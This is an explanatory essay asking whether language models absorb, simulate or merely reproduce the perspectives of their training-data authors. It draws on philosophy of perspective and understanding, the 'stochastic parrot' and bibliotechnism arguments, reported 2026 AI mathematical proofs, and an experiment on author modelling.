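# Whether language models absorb the perspectives of the authors they are trained on

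## How language models learn from text, and what it means to have a perspective

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train them on huge collections of books, news articles, forum posts, computer code and other documents. Millions of people wrote these documents, each with some outlook on the world. Researchers disagree about what training does with those outlooks. Some think a model only reproduces the writers' words. Others think it simulates the writers, predicting what a person with a given outlook would say without sharing that outlook. Still others argue that a model can come to hold a perspective that guides its own answers.

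The disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how training works, and harder still while the word "perspective" covers several different things.

### Learning by prediction

Take the sentence "The ministry said that unemployment had fallen." The training software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here each word can count as one token. The model receives "The ministry said that unemployment had" and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

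p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the score of token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that "risen" has a probability of 0.45 and "fallen" 0.30, while all other tokens share the remaining 0.25.

The actual next word was "fallen", to which the model had given a probability of 0.30. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the model had given "fallen" a probability of 1, the error would have been zero. With a probability of 0.01, it would have been about 4.6.

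The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. For each weight, the software works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. This raises the score of the correct token in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1 (0.70 for "fallen") and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability (0.45 for "risen"). If the same words came up again, the probability of "fallen" might be 0.31 and the error 1.17. In practice, the software averages the error over a large batch of text from many documents before each step, and repeats this until it has processed trillions of tokens.

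A model uses the same weights for every sentence, so a training step that makes "fallen" more likely after "unemployment had" also very slightly shifts the predictions after "the jobless rate had" and countless other phrases. This sharing lets a model handle sentences that no document contains. It also means that the weights keep no separate record of each document or its author, so a developer can't remove an essay by deleting its entry. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that the training data contained in many copies, but it generates them one token at a time, by the same process that produces everything else.

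The error doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the ministry lied about unemployment, "fallen" is still the right answer because it is the word on the page. The best prediction does depend heavily on the text before the missing word, which may include a headline or a writer's name, and a good prediction under one writer's name can be a poor one under another's. To reach a low error over the whole collection, a model therefore has to fit its predictions to each author, but it doesn't have to agree with any of them.

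Developers call this first and largest training stage pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. When a user types a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a particular manner and values. Developers commonly start by training the model to predict the assistant's side of sample conversations. They then have the model write many answers, which people or other models score, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

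Fine-tuning is a general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a researcher on the collected works of one author. The arithmetic can be exactly the same as in pretraining, but the rest of the internet no longer dilutes the influence of the chosen texts in every batch. Pasting a text into a conversation affects the answers in that conversation but doesn't change the model's weights.

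### Opinions, dispositions and points of view

A newspaper columnist might publish 300 essays and express distrust of official statistics in nearly all of them. She might write that the unemployment rate leaves out people who gave up looking for work, that the inflation index leaves out what poor households buy, and that the police undercount burglaries. What would it mean for a model to take on her perspective?

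One answer is that her perspective is the list of her opinions. Pollsters measure perspectives this way, with questionnaires, and the advantage is that anyone can check a model's answers against hers. But the list covers only subjects she has already written about, and her regular readers could also say with some confidence what she would make of a new one, such as a government index of national happiness.

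The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's (2019) account in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* explains what those readers know. Camp starts with characterizations, which are people's intuitive pictures of particular subjects. A characterization of a politician includes biography, gestures, past actions and the feelings these arouse, all arranged by prominence and centrality. Prominence is how readily someone notices or remembers a feature. Centrality is how much the feature explains, measured roughly by how far one's thinking about the subject would have to change if the feature turned out to be absent. Camp observes that the two can differ, since Barack Obama's ears may be prominent in someone's picture of him without explaining anything about him.

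A perspective, in this account, is a disposition to form characterizations of one kind rather than another across an open-ended range of subjects. It has no fixed content. A person's perspective appears in what the person tends to notice, which explanations come to mind, and how the person responds. When the columnist meets a statistic, she first notices who compiled it and whether the definition has changed since last year. She gives more weight to what a shopkeeper tells her than to a national average. When the two disagree, she nearly always explains the difference by saying that the office that published the figure had an interest in it. Her opinions about unemployment, inflation and burglary follow from these habits and the facts of each case.

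Camp's strongest evidence against equating a perspective with a set of doctrines comes from religion. In a 2008 Pew survey, 51% of evangelical Christians said that religions other than Christianity can lead to eternal life, and 26% said that atheists can reach salvation. In a later Pew survey, 95% of evangelical leaders called such beliefs incompatible with being a good evangelical. The dissenters still identify as evangelicals, and Camp thinks they are right to, because they notice, care about and explain many things in the same way as orthodox evangelicals. One could reply that people can identify with a group without sharing its outlook, and that the surveys did not measure what people habitually notice. But the surveys do show that a checklist of beliefs can exclude many people who consider themselves evangelicals and are generally regarded as such.

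Sincerely endorsing a perspective is not enough to have it either. Camp points out that a person can approve of a way of seeing things without seeing things that way, as students do when they first meet an idealized scientific model. The reverse also happens, as when a stereotype continues to influence the reactions of someone who rejects it. A chatbot has a sceptical opinion of official figures but lacks the sceptical disposition if it recommends scepticism whenever a user asks about them, then builds a household budget on the official rent index without questioning it.

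People also adopt perspectives temporarily. The abstract of Camp's talk *Perspectives in Imaginative Engagement with Fiction*, from Swarthmore College, mentions the reader of *Gone with the Wind* who hopes that Scarlett will rebuild her plantation and gives little thought to freeing the slaves. Few such readers would take that attitude to a real plantation. Camp distinguishes a borrowed perspective from a person's own mainly by the range of situations in which the person shows the disposition. The more varied the situations, the more plausible it is to call the perspective theirs. Camp adds that there is not always a principled answer to whether a perspective is someone's own, and that it is often more accurate to describe how much two perspectives overlap and how stable they are.

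Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* uses "point of view" in a different sense. For Nagel, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. A bat that finds its way by echolocation has a point of view in this sense, though it has no opinions. The columnist has one too, and she would still have it if she came to trust every figure the government publishes. Whether a language model has this kind of point of view is a question about consciousness, and nothing the model writes about unemployment could answer it.

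Camp's sense of "perspective" best fits the dispute about training. From here on, a perspective is a lasting way of noticing, weighing and explaining things, from which particular opinions follow. "Outlook" and "viewpoint" mean the same. The fit is imperfect because Camp counts emotional responses as part of a perspective, and if models feel nothing, they can share that part only in what they write. But noticing, weighing and explaining leave traces in text that an observer can measure without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

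### Knowing facts and understanding them

A model might store every claim in the 300 essays and miss what connects them. Philosophers describe this gap as the difference between knowing and understanding. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats a standard example in which parents tell their child that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child may know why the house burned but be unable to explain how wiring starts a fire. *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) uses the example of a 1991 Volkswagen whose gauges have all stopped working. The mechanic blames the ignition switch, and the driver has every reason to accept this but has no idea how a bad switch could stop a speedometer.

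Accepting more facts does not necessarily lead to understanding. Grimm imagines a student who accepts each line of a mathematical proof on the teacher's word, along with the teacher's explanation of why each line matters, and still does not grasp why the theorem is true. Grimm borrows the philosopher James Woodward's proposal that grasping is an ability to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. Someone who understands the gauges can say what else would and would not fail if the switch did.

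Jonathan Kvanvig, whose 2003 book did much to revive the subject, describes understanding as a body of information together with a grasp of the explanatory connections in it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, breaks that grasp down into abilities that one can test. Suppose that p is the claim "the fall in the unemployment rate exaggerates the improvement in the job market", and that q is the reason for it, "people who have given up looking for work no longer count as unemployed". Someone who understands why p is true can, in suitable circumstances:

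- follow another person's explanation of p, and give one in their own words;
- draw the conclusion p from q, and supply q as the explanation when they hear only p;
- do both of these things for a similar case that is not quite the same.

The similar case might be burglary. A person who understands the point about unemployment can work out that, when householders have stopped reporting break-ins, a fall in recorded burglaries exaggerates the improvement in safety. Hills drew up the list for moral claims, but nothing in it is specific to morality.

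New cases reveal whether a person understands something. Hills cites Peter, a character from an article by the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter opposes sexism and can recognize it when it is blatant. When friends explain why a subtler remark was sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he then fails to spot the next one. Someone like Peter has true beliefs, good will and a stock of examples, but still can't use them to recognize new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the opposite example of car mechanics who know how engines work and can therefore make sense of one they have never seen before.

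Philosophers dispute whether understanding differs from knowledge. Kvanvig thinks it does, because understanding survives a kind of luck that destroys knowledge. In his example, a reader happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanche from a shelf of bad ones. Kvanvig argues that the reader understands why the Comanche dominated the southern plains but doesn't know it, because the reader's beliefs could too easily have been false. Grimm replies that the reader has either both knowledge and understanding or neither. Most people will credit the reader with both if a real expert wrote the book, he argues, and with neither if the writer used a Ouija board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other critics, who accept that understanding requires abilities but argue that ordinary knowledge requires them too.

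The disagreement over luck matters somewhat for language models because their training text mixes the work of experts and cranks. If Grimm is right, whether a model understands depends partly on where it got its connections. But neither Kvanvig nor Grimm would credit a model with understanding if it could not trace the connections at all, so a test of that ability is useful to both.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another in words. Hills thinks this usually can't happen, because understanding is more like knowing how to swim than knowing a train time, and abilities come with practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on an understanding of the delay in one word, provided the listener already knows how traffic works. Pretraining resembles both hearsay and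 practice, because all of its material is other people's words, but the model has to produce every next token itself and is corrected each time.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei builds a formal logic in which an agent can meet a first, second or n-th standard for understanding why something is so, and in which one agent can understand it better than another. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round meets a classroom standard but would fail in an astrophysics seminar. Grimm is sympathetic to a similar idea about the Volkswagen, that the driver may understand a little because he knows the gauges would have worked with a good switch. Human understanding is itself an uneven standard for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets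 its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken.

Understanding and perspective are different, and a model could have either without the other. Hills holds that understanding requires truth, so nobody can understand why the inflation index is rigged if it is not rigged. So if the columnist is wrong about the index, her perspective gives her no understanding of it. A statistician who thinks she is wrong can still understand very well why she believes what she does, and could write her next essay for her.

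### Four tests

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on the columnist's essays and wants to find out what it has learned from them. The researcher could use four tests, each more demanding than the last.

1. The model can repeat her claims. Asked what she wrote about the inflation index, it gives her argument or her very sentences.
2. The model can write in her style. It produces a new column with her dry openings, her shopkeepers and her habit of ending on a number.
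3. The model can predict her view of a new case, on a subject that none of the 300 essays touches.
4. The model reasons as she does when nobody has mentioned her, and when nothing in the request calls for her manner or her opinions.

Repeating an author's claims is evidence only of reproduction, meaning that the model has retained her words. Writing new sentences in her style is simulation, but possibly only of her voice. A good parodist can catch a writer's rhythm and get the writer's judgments wrong, and a model could likewise use an author's favourite phrases to state a conclusion she would never reach.

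The proper test of whether a model can simulate her perspective is whether it can predict her view of a new case. If the researcher asks about a new happiness index, a model that has learned only "she distrusts official statistics" will pass. A better case is one where that slogan and her actual habits of thought lead to opposite answers, such as a ministry publishing a count of bridges that it failed to inspect. A model relying on the slogan would predict that she distrusts the count. But she distrusts numbers that serve the publisher's interest, and this one embarrasses the ministry, so a reader who has understood her would expect her to believe it, or even to suspect that the true figure is higher. Peter could not make this kind of prediction. The researcher should also score the reasons as well as the verdict, since a model that guesses between "trust" and "distrust" will be right half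 the time.

The statistician does all this without holding the columnist's perspective, and a model could too. For example, it could produce her as one of many personas, characters whose way of speaking and acting it can generate on request, and drop the persona as soon as the request ends.

A test of whether the model holds her perspective therefore has to use prompts that don't mention her. Suppose a user who is thinking of moving house pastes in official tables of rents and crime for two towns and asks which is the better choice. The model might look first at who compiled the tables and whether the definitions match, or give the user's own impressions of the towns more weight than the averages. These habits would not by themselves be evidence of her influence, because statisticians also teach people to check definitions, and the pretraining data will have included plenty of their writing.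 The researcher needs to compare the model with the same model before it was fine-tuned on her essays, or with a copy fine-tuned on 300 essays by somebody else. The clearest sign of her influence would be a habit of explaining figures by the publisher's interests, especially where a statistician would give a more ordinary explanation.

The tests are ranked by how much passing each one implies about the model's relation to the columnist's perspective. A model doesn't have to pass the lower tests to pass the higher ones. People often keep a teacher's way of approaching problems long after they have forgotten every lecture, and a model might similarly have absorbed the columnist's habits but be unable to quote a line of her work.

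Even if a model clearly passes the last test, someone who believes that models only ever simulate can say that it is still playing a part, just without her name attached. Researchers can look for further evidence in patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts. The most useful evidence from behaviour alone is range, which Camp also recommends as evidence about people. If the suspicion about who did the counting appears only in conversations about the economy, the model may have recognized the setting of the essays. That explanation is less plausible if the same suspicion also appears in conversations about hospital waiting times, restaurant ratings and a football club's attendance figures.

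## The view that models only reproduce their authors' words

The simplest account is that a model takes only words from its authors. If this is right, a model trained on a columnist's essays has her sentences and the patterns in them, but nothing that deserves to be called an outlook. Most people who hold this view accept that a model often writes sentences nobody has written before, but they claim that any meaning or opinion in those sentences came from the human writers or comes from the reader.

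In April 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *April fools bring May hallucinations* that a language model "just spits back (sometimes in transmogrified form) what it has read". His example was a Google AI search summary that took seriously an April Fools' joke by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about AI and a problem that did not exist. The incident is weak support for such a general claim, because people also repeat jokes they haven't checked, and the system's task was to summarize search results. There are much better arguments for the view.

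### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known of these arguments in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It depends on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes in a text file. Meaning is the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to get across, which Bender and Koller call communicative intent. In symbols,

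M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, and the window is not part of the sentence. A model's training text contains a great many expressions but no intents.

Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. It also learns that certain words appear in similar contexts, so it can treat "coconut" and "mango" somewhat alike.

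The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B. It handles small talk well because it has plenty of earlier exchanges to imitate. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus couldn't follow the instructions even if it had the materials, since it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B used to greet A's inventions with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

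Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned meaning. Its earlier replies worked because A gave them meaning when she read them, and the bear attack only exposed what the octopus had lacked from the start. They argue that a language model trained only on text is in the same position, so it cannot learn meaning, regardless of its size or how much text it is trained on.

The bear example is the easier part of the argument to answer, because people have written a great deal about bears, sticks and improvised weapons, and a current chatbot would give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller can reply that A would still be the only one who knew what a stick was, but then their argument depends almost entirely on their definition of meaning, which other researchers reject. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes two alternatives.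 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meanings consist of relations among concepts, many of which can be learned from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. On that account, whether a model can refer to Shakespeare depends on whether it belongs to that community too. Evidence about the concepts inside models is also relevant to how much they can learn from text alone.

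The octopus learns to predict B's replies, including B's habitual praise for every invention, so it partly imitates a person. It fails when A's situation is unlike anything in the earlier messages, much as a model that knew only the columnist's slogan would fail on the ministry's bridge count.

### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for how the octopus's answers could satisfy A for so long without it understanding her. When people talk, they rely on shared background, and each keeps track of what the other believes and is trying to say. Readers of a stranger's writing similarly form a partial picture of the writer and use it to interpret the words. They do the same with text from a model, although, in this account, there is no writer to picture. Bender, Gebru and colleagues therefore say that the text's coherence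 comes from the reader's interpretation. They call the model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability) because it stitches together pieces of language it has observed, using information about how they combine but without reference to what they mean.

In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the beginning of a set of questions and answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. It continued in the same format and supplied a detailed military career for the group's leader. It is hard to read such an answer without imagining that a knowledgeable person wrote it.

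Bender, Gebru and colleagues are right that readers form a picture of the writer, but readers do this whether or not a writer exists, so it isn't evidence for or against one. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from comprehension tests and found that models had been relying on them. The results were good evidence about the tests and about models of the time, such as Google's BERT, but they don't transfer to models built five years later.

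Bender, Gebru and colleagues also warn that models absorb a "hegemonic worldview", the outlook of the groups that dominate the written record, which the image of a parrot would not suggest. One of their examples is the choice between "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants". Another is the use of "tantrum" for a woman's account of the sexism she has experienced, which presents her as childish and the sexism as normal. A model learns these associations and may strengthen them. It may also keep them after society has moved on. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about shootings of Black people and connected new cases with earlier ones. A model trained before that change would still describe the shootings in the older way.

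This is consistent if outlooks leave traces in wording that a system can repeat without understanding, as a tape recorder repeats an accent. But the comparison works less well for "tantrum". If a model uses the word for complaints that no author ever described, it has a general tendency to describe certain kinds of situations in a certain way and is no longer just replaying a sentence. That tendency is close to a perspective in Camp's sense, or at least to the part of one that shows in writing.

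### Meaning at second hand

If a model's words have no connection with meaning, as the octopus argument holds, then a chatbot's correct answer about Shakespeare's birthday would seem as meaningless as a random string of letters. A subtler version of the view, which the philosopher Lederman and the linguist Mahowald call "bibliotechnism", avoids this problem. On this view, a model is a technology for handling text, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its text can still mean something because the original authors' text did.

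If a loose page of a Shakespeare biography flew into a broken photocopier and was copied by accident, the name on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes would link it to the name the biographer wrote. Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's words have basic meaning and that the copy has derivative meaning. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning.

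Models, however, write sentences they have not copied from anyone. To see how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a collection of texts and prints them in a row. Each word inherits its meaning, but the row is not a sentence, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". That would be an accident, like sand blown into the shape of writing by the wind. Another program takes an existing sentence and replaces each name with a randomly chosen one. It could produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had thought of it before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

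Grammatical structure isn't enough, however, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model passes on the intelligibility of its training text. As a rough test, they ask whether a model would reliably write intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Current models clearly do the first, and very plausibly would do the second. So a model could write a column about the happiness index unlike anything the columnist published, and every sentence in it could still get its meaning from her and other writers.

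New names are a harder problem for bibliotechnists than new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using only the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description plausibly fits Robespierre. But presumably no author had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. A stronger example would be a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and then discusses them by name, because no author could have named the parts before the picture existed. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this but did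 not measure how reliably they do.

To explain such cases, a bibliotechnist has to find a human whose intentions could give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rate answers in post-training might connect a model's words to the world. But models that have had no such training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The developers might intend everything the model writes to count as language. The maker of a precise thermometer similarly intends every reading to indicate a temperature, including temperatures nobody has ever thought about. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
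- The user might intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description. But if a random process happened to generate the same request, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the reference by understanding the text. But readers can also make sense of words that the wind has written in sand, and those words mean nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald think the bibliotechnist's most promising option is to say that the reader gives a new name its reference. Their objections to this mostly appeal to intuitions about strange cases, and someone who doesn't share those intuitions can resist them. In the actual experiment, a person asked for a new name, and that request plausibly did much to determine what the name referred to. Lederman and Mahowald's stronger, more general objection is that each repair makes bibliotechnism more complicated, while the hypothesis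 that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre is simple and predicts how the model will answer further questions. Whether a useful explanation of this kind is enough for a model to have intentions, or only something like them, depends on what beliefs and intentions are in general.

The implications for perspectives are modest either way. A royalist and a revolutionary could both call Robespierre Marion Starlight.

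### Models as markets

Bibliotechnism grew out of the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries and printing presses. She later developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Their 2025 article in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, adds a comparison with markets, bureaucracies and elections. This changes the view considerably, because these institutions do more than store what people have said.

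Farrell and colleagues think that a language model does for writing something like what a market price does for knowledge. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, though none of them knows everything that went into it. The price depends on what people know and goes beyond it, but nobody supposes that the market has opinions. A model similarly forms a summary of writing that permanently loses much of the detail, and people can use the summary to turn ornate prose into plain language or a simple argument into flowery metaphor. In this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) describes models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

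Farrell and Shalizi take this further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which describes a model as creating a social relationship between its users and the people who wrote its training text. The machinery hides this relationship, so users think they are dealing only with a machine. In one of their examples, a model might explain in plausible detail how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, even if no senior official had written about them. Farrell and Shalizi thus concede that a model can go beyond what its authors wrote. If it can extend a doctrine to cases the drafters never considered, it could presumably also work out what the columnist would think of the bridge count. It would then be able to simulate her perspective, and Farrell and Shalizi could accept this without regarding the model as an agent.

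Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents. They say that such agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models, they argue, simply generate text and images by sampling, and have no conception of truth and falsity. But their comparison of models with markets doesn't support the claim about truth and falsity. Even if a model began as a summary of other people's writing, it could have acquired abilities that a market price lacks, and one would have to examine what the model does to find out. People also get most of their ideas from their culture, and they still have views of their own.

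### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, models solved several famous problems that nobody had solved before, which they should have been unable to do if they could only reproduce what they had read. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. It found an infinite family of arrangements that improve on the best previous solution. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), reports that the model did this autonomously and quotes mathematicians who credited AI with original ideas.

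The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that gives the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the core of Lean is a small program that tests each step against basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of this core in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely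 to appear in another.

Alpöge describes Claude's part in the proof in a letter that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions take the place of ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at a point. Multiplicity is hard to find over the integers because one can't differentiate whole numbers as one can functions. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. This led them to chains of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge mentions this as one of tens of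 such moments.

The proof therefore builds on earlier human work, and a human expert chose the problem and the approach. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. But human proofs also build on earlier work. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Checking software can reject a bad step, but Claude or Alpöge still had to find the good ones. Neither Marcus's description of a model that just spits back what it has read nor the "haphazard" stitching in the definition of a stochastic parrot fits this work.

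The proof is less of a problem for bibliotechnism, because its defenders never claimed that models can't produce anything new. They can say that the symbols in the proof mean what mathematicians and the designers of Lean made them mean. But a proof this long almost certainly has to name many intermediate results that nobody had described before. Readers can't give all those names their reference, since nobody could read the whole proof. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". The comparison with a thermometer helps the bibliotechnist more here than it did in the case of Marion Starlight, because Lean's designers intended every valid definition to refer to something and wrote rules that determine what it refers to.

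The best reply for defenders of the wider view is that producing new content doesn't require a viewpoint of one's own. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it has no outlook on arithmetic. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone notices or cares about, so it can't be used to infer the perspective of whoever found the proof. It also doesn't show that the finder understands why the theorem is true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Alpöge's method did extend to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the kind of similar case Hills asks for, but when the proof came out there was still no explanation that people could follow.

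This reply is right about the finished proof but less convincing about the search for it. A calculator follows a fixed procedure, whereas nobody had a procedure for finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To suggest √X, Claude had to recognize which part of Stepanov's argument needed a substitute and how much of it. Camp counts this kind of noticing and weighing as part of having a perspective. The habit may be limited to mathematics, and Claude may have acquired it from the work of thousands of mathematicians, but training would still have given it more than their words. It is much less clear that Claude has a wider viewpoint of its own, and a proof is poor evidence on that question.

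### Whose opinion is in the column

Suppose a reader asks a model fine-tuned on the columnist's essays for a column on the new happiness index, and the model writes that before believing the figure, people should ask which minister needs them to be happy. Defenders of the view would say that the suspicion is still the columnist's, and that the model passes it on much as a library passes on the opinions in its books, except that the model can also rearrange them and apply them to new subjects. The model could still be harmful or important, just as a library's books can change what thousands of readers think about inflation even though the library has no position on it.

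The view also affects who gets credit and blame. The columnist deserves some credit for a good argument in the new column, even if she never wrote a sentence of it. If the column contains a false claim, she is not to blame, and it would make no sense to accuse the model of lying. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest that one way to test a system for communicative intent is to ask whether it, or the organization using it, is accountable for the truth of its output. In this case, only the organization could be accountable.

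If the model passes on only traces of her perspective, those traces should be strongest on the subjects she wrote about most. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Her 300 essays are a tiny part of a pretraining collection, so a base model would probably blend her suspicion of whoever publishes a figure into the general scepticism of newspapers. Fine-tuning on her essays should preserve more of that suspicion, but her influence should still fade as the subject moves away from official statistics. If her suspicion also appeared unprompted in answers about restaurants or football, it would be hard to call this a trace of her words, because she never wrote about either subject.

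## The view that models simulate authors without sharing their outlook

Many researchers believe that a language model can imitate any author in its training data without sharing that author's views. Similarly, a statistician who has read all of a columnist's essays could write her next one and still think she is wrong about inflation. On this view, a model learns enough about who writes what to continue an essay as its author would, even on a subject the author never wrote about. It can do the same for the author's opponents, and is no more committed to one side than the other. Unlike the statistician, who has a personal opinion about inflation, a model has no opinion of its own according to the strictest versions of this view.

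### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

The argument for this view begins with the training task. A document seldom lists its author's beliefs, but those beliefs affect the choice of words throughout, so a model that can work out what kind of person is writing will make smaller errors. In symbols,

P(w | t) = Σ P(a | t) × P(w | a, t)

Here t is the text so far, w is a possible next word, and the sum runs over the possible authors a. P(a | t) is the probability that a wrote t, and P(w | a, t) is the probability that a would continue t with w. An "author" can be a named person or a type of person, perhaps in a certain mood or with a certain purpose.

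Suppose that 1 in 100 writers on unemployment is a sceptic like the columnist, so the odds that a new article comes from a sceptic are 1 to 99. The article opens by quoting a shopkeeper and then mentions "the ministry's preferred measure". Suppose that each of these clues is 50 times as likely in a sceptic's article as in anyone else's, and that, for a given type of author, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the other. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds by 50. The shopkeeper's quote raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, and the mention of the ministry raises them to 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

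The guess about the author then changes the prediction. If the next sentence starts "The fall in unemployment is", a sceptic might continue with "convenient" 20% of the time, and other writers 0.2%. Before either clue, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.4%. After both clues, it gives about 19%. If the next word is "convenient", the error drops from about 5.5 to 1.6. A clue will sometimes mislead, as when the article is a parody. But averaged over all the text, the best predictions that use the clues are never worse than the best that ignore them, and they are better wherever different authors would write different things.

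This arithmetic doesn't require the model to agree with the sceptic. But the formula is a general fact about probability that holds for any text that could have more than one author, so it can't show that a model actually represents authors when it predicts the next word. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside a model.

### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of claims, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten claims by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them. The articles did not include the author's type.

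When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and the other 36% only with type O. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training data, so the network had learned to keep to one author within an article. It also kept an internal record of the author's type, which a simple classifier could identify with 98% accuracy from the network's activity halfway through an article. This record influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for type-A articles, it produced type-A claims 89% of the time.

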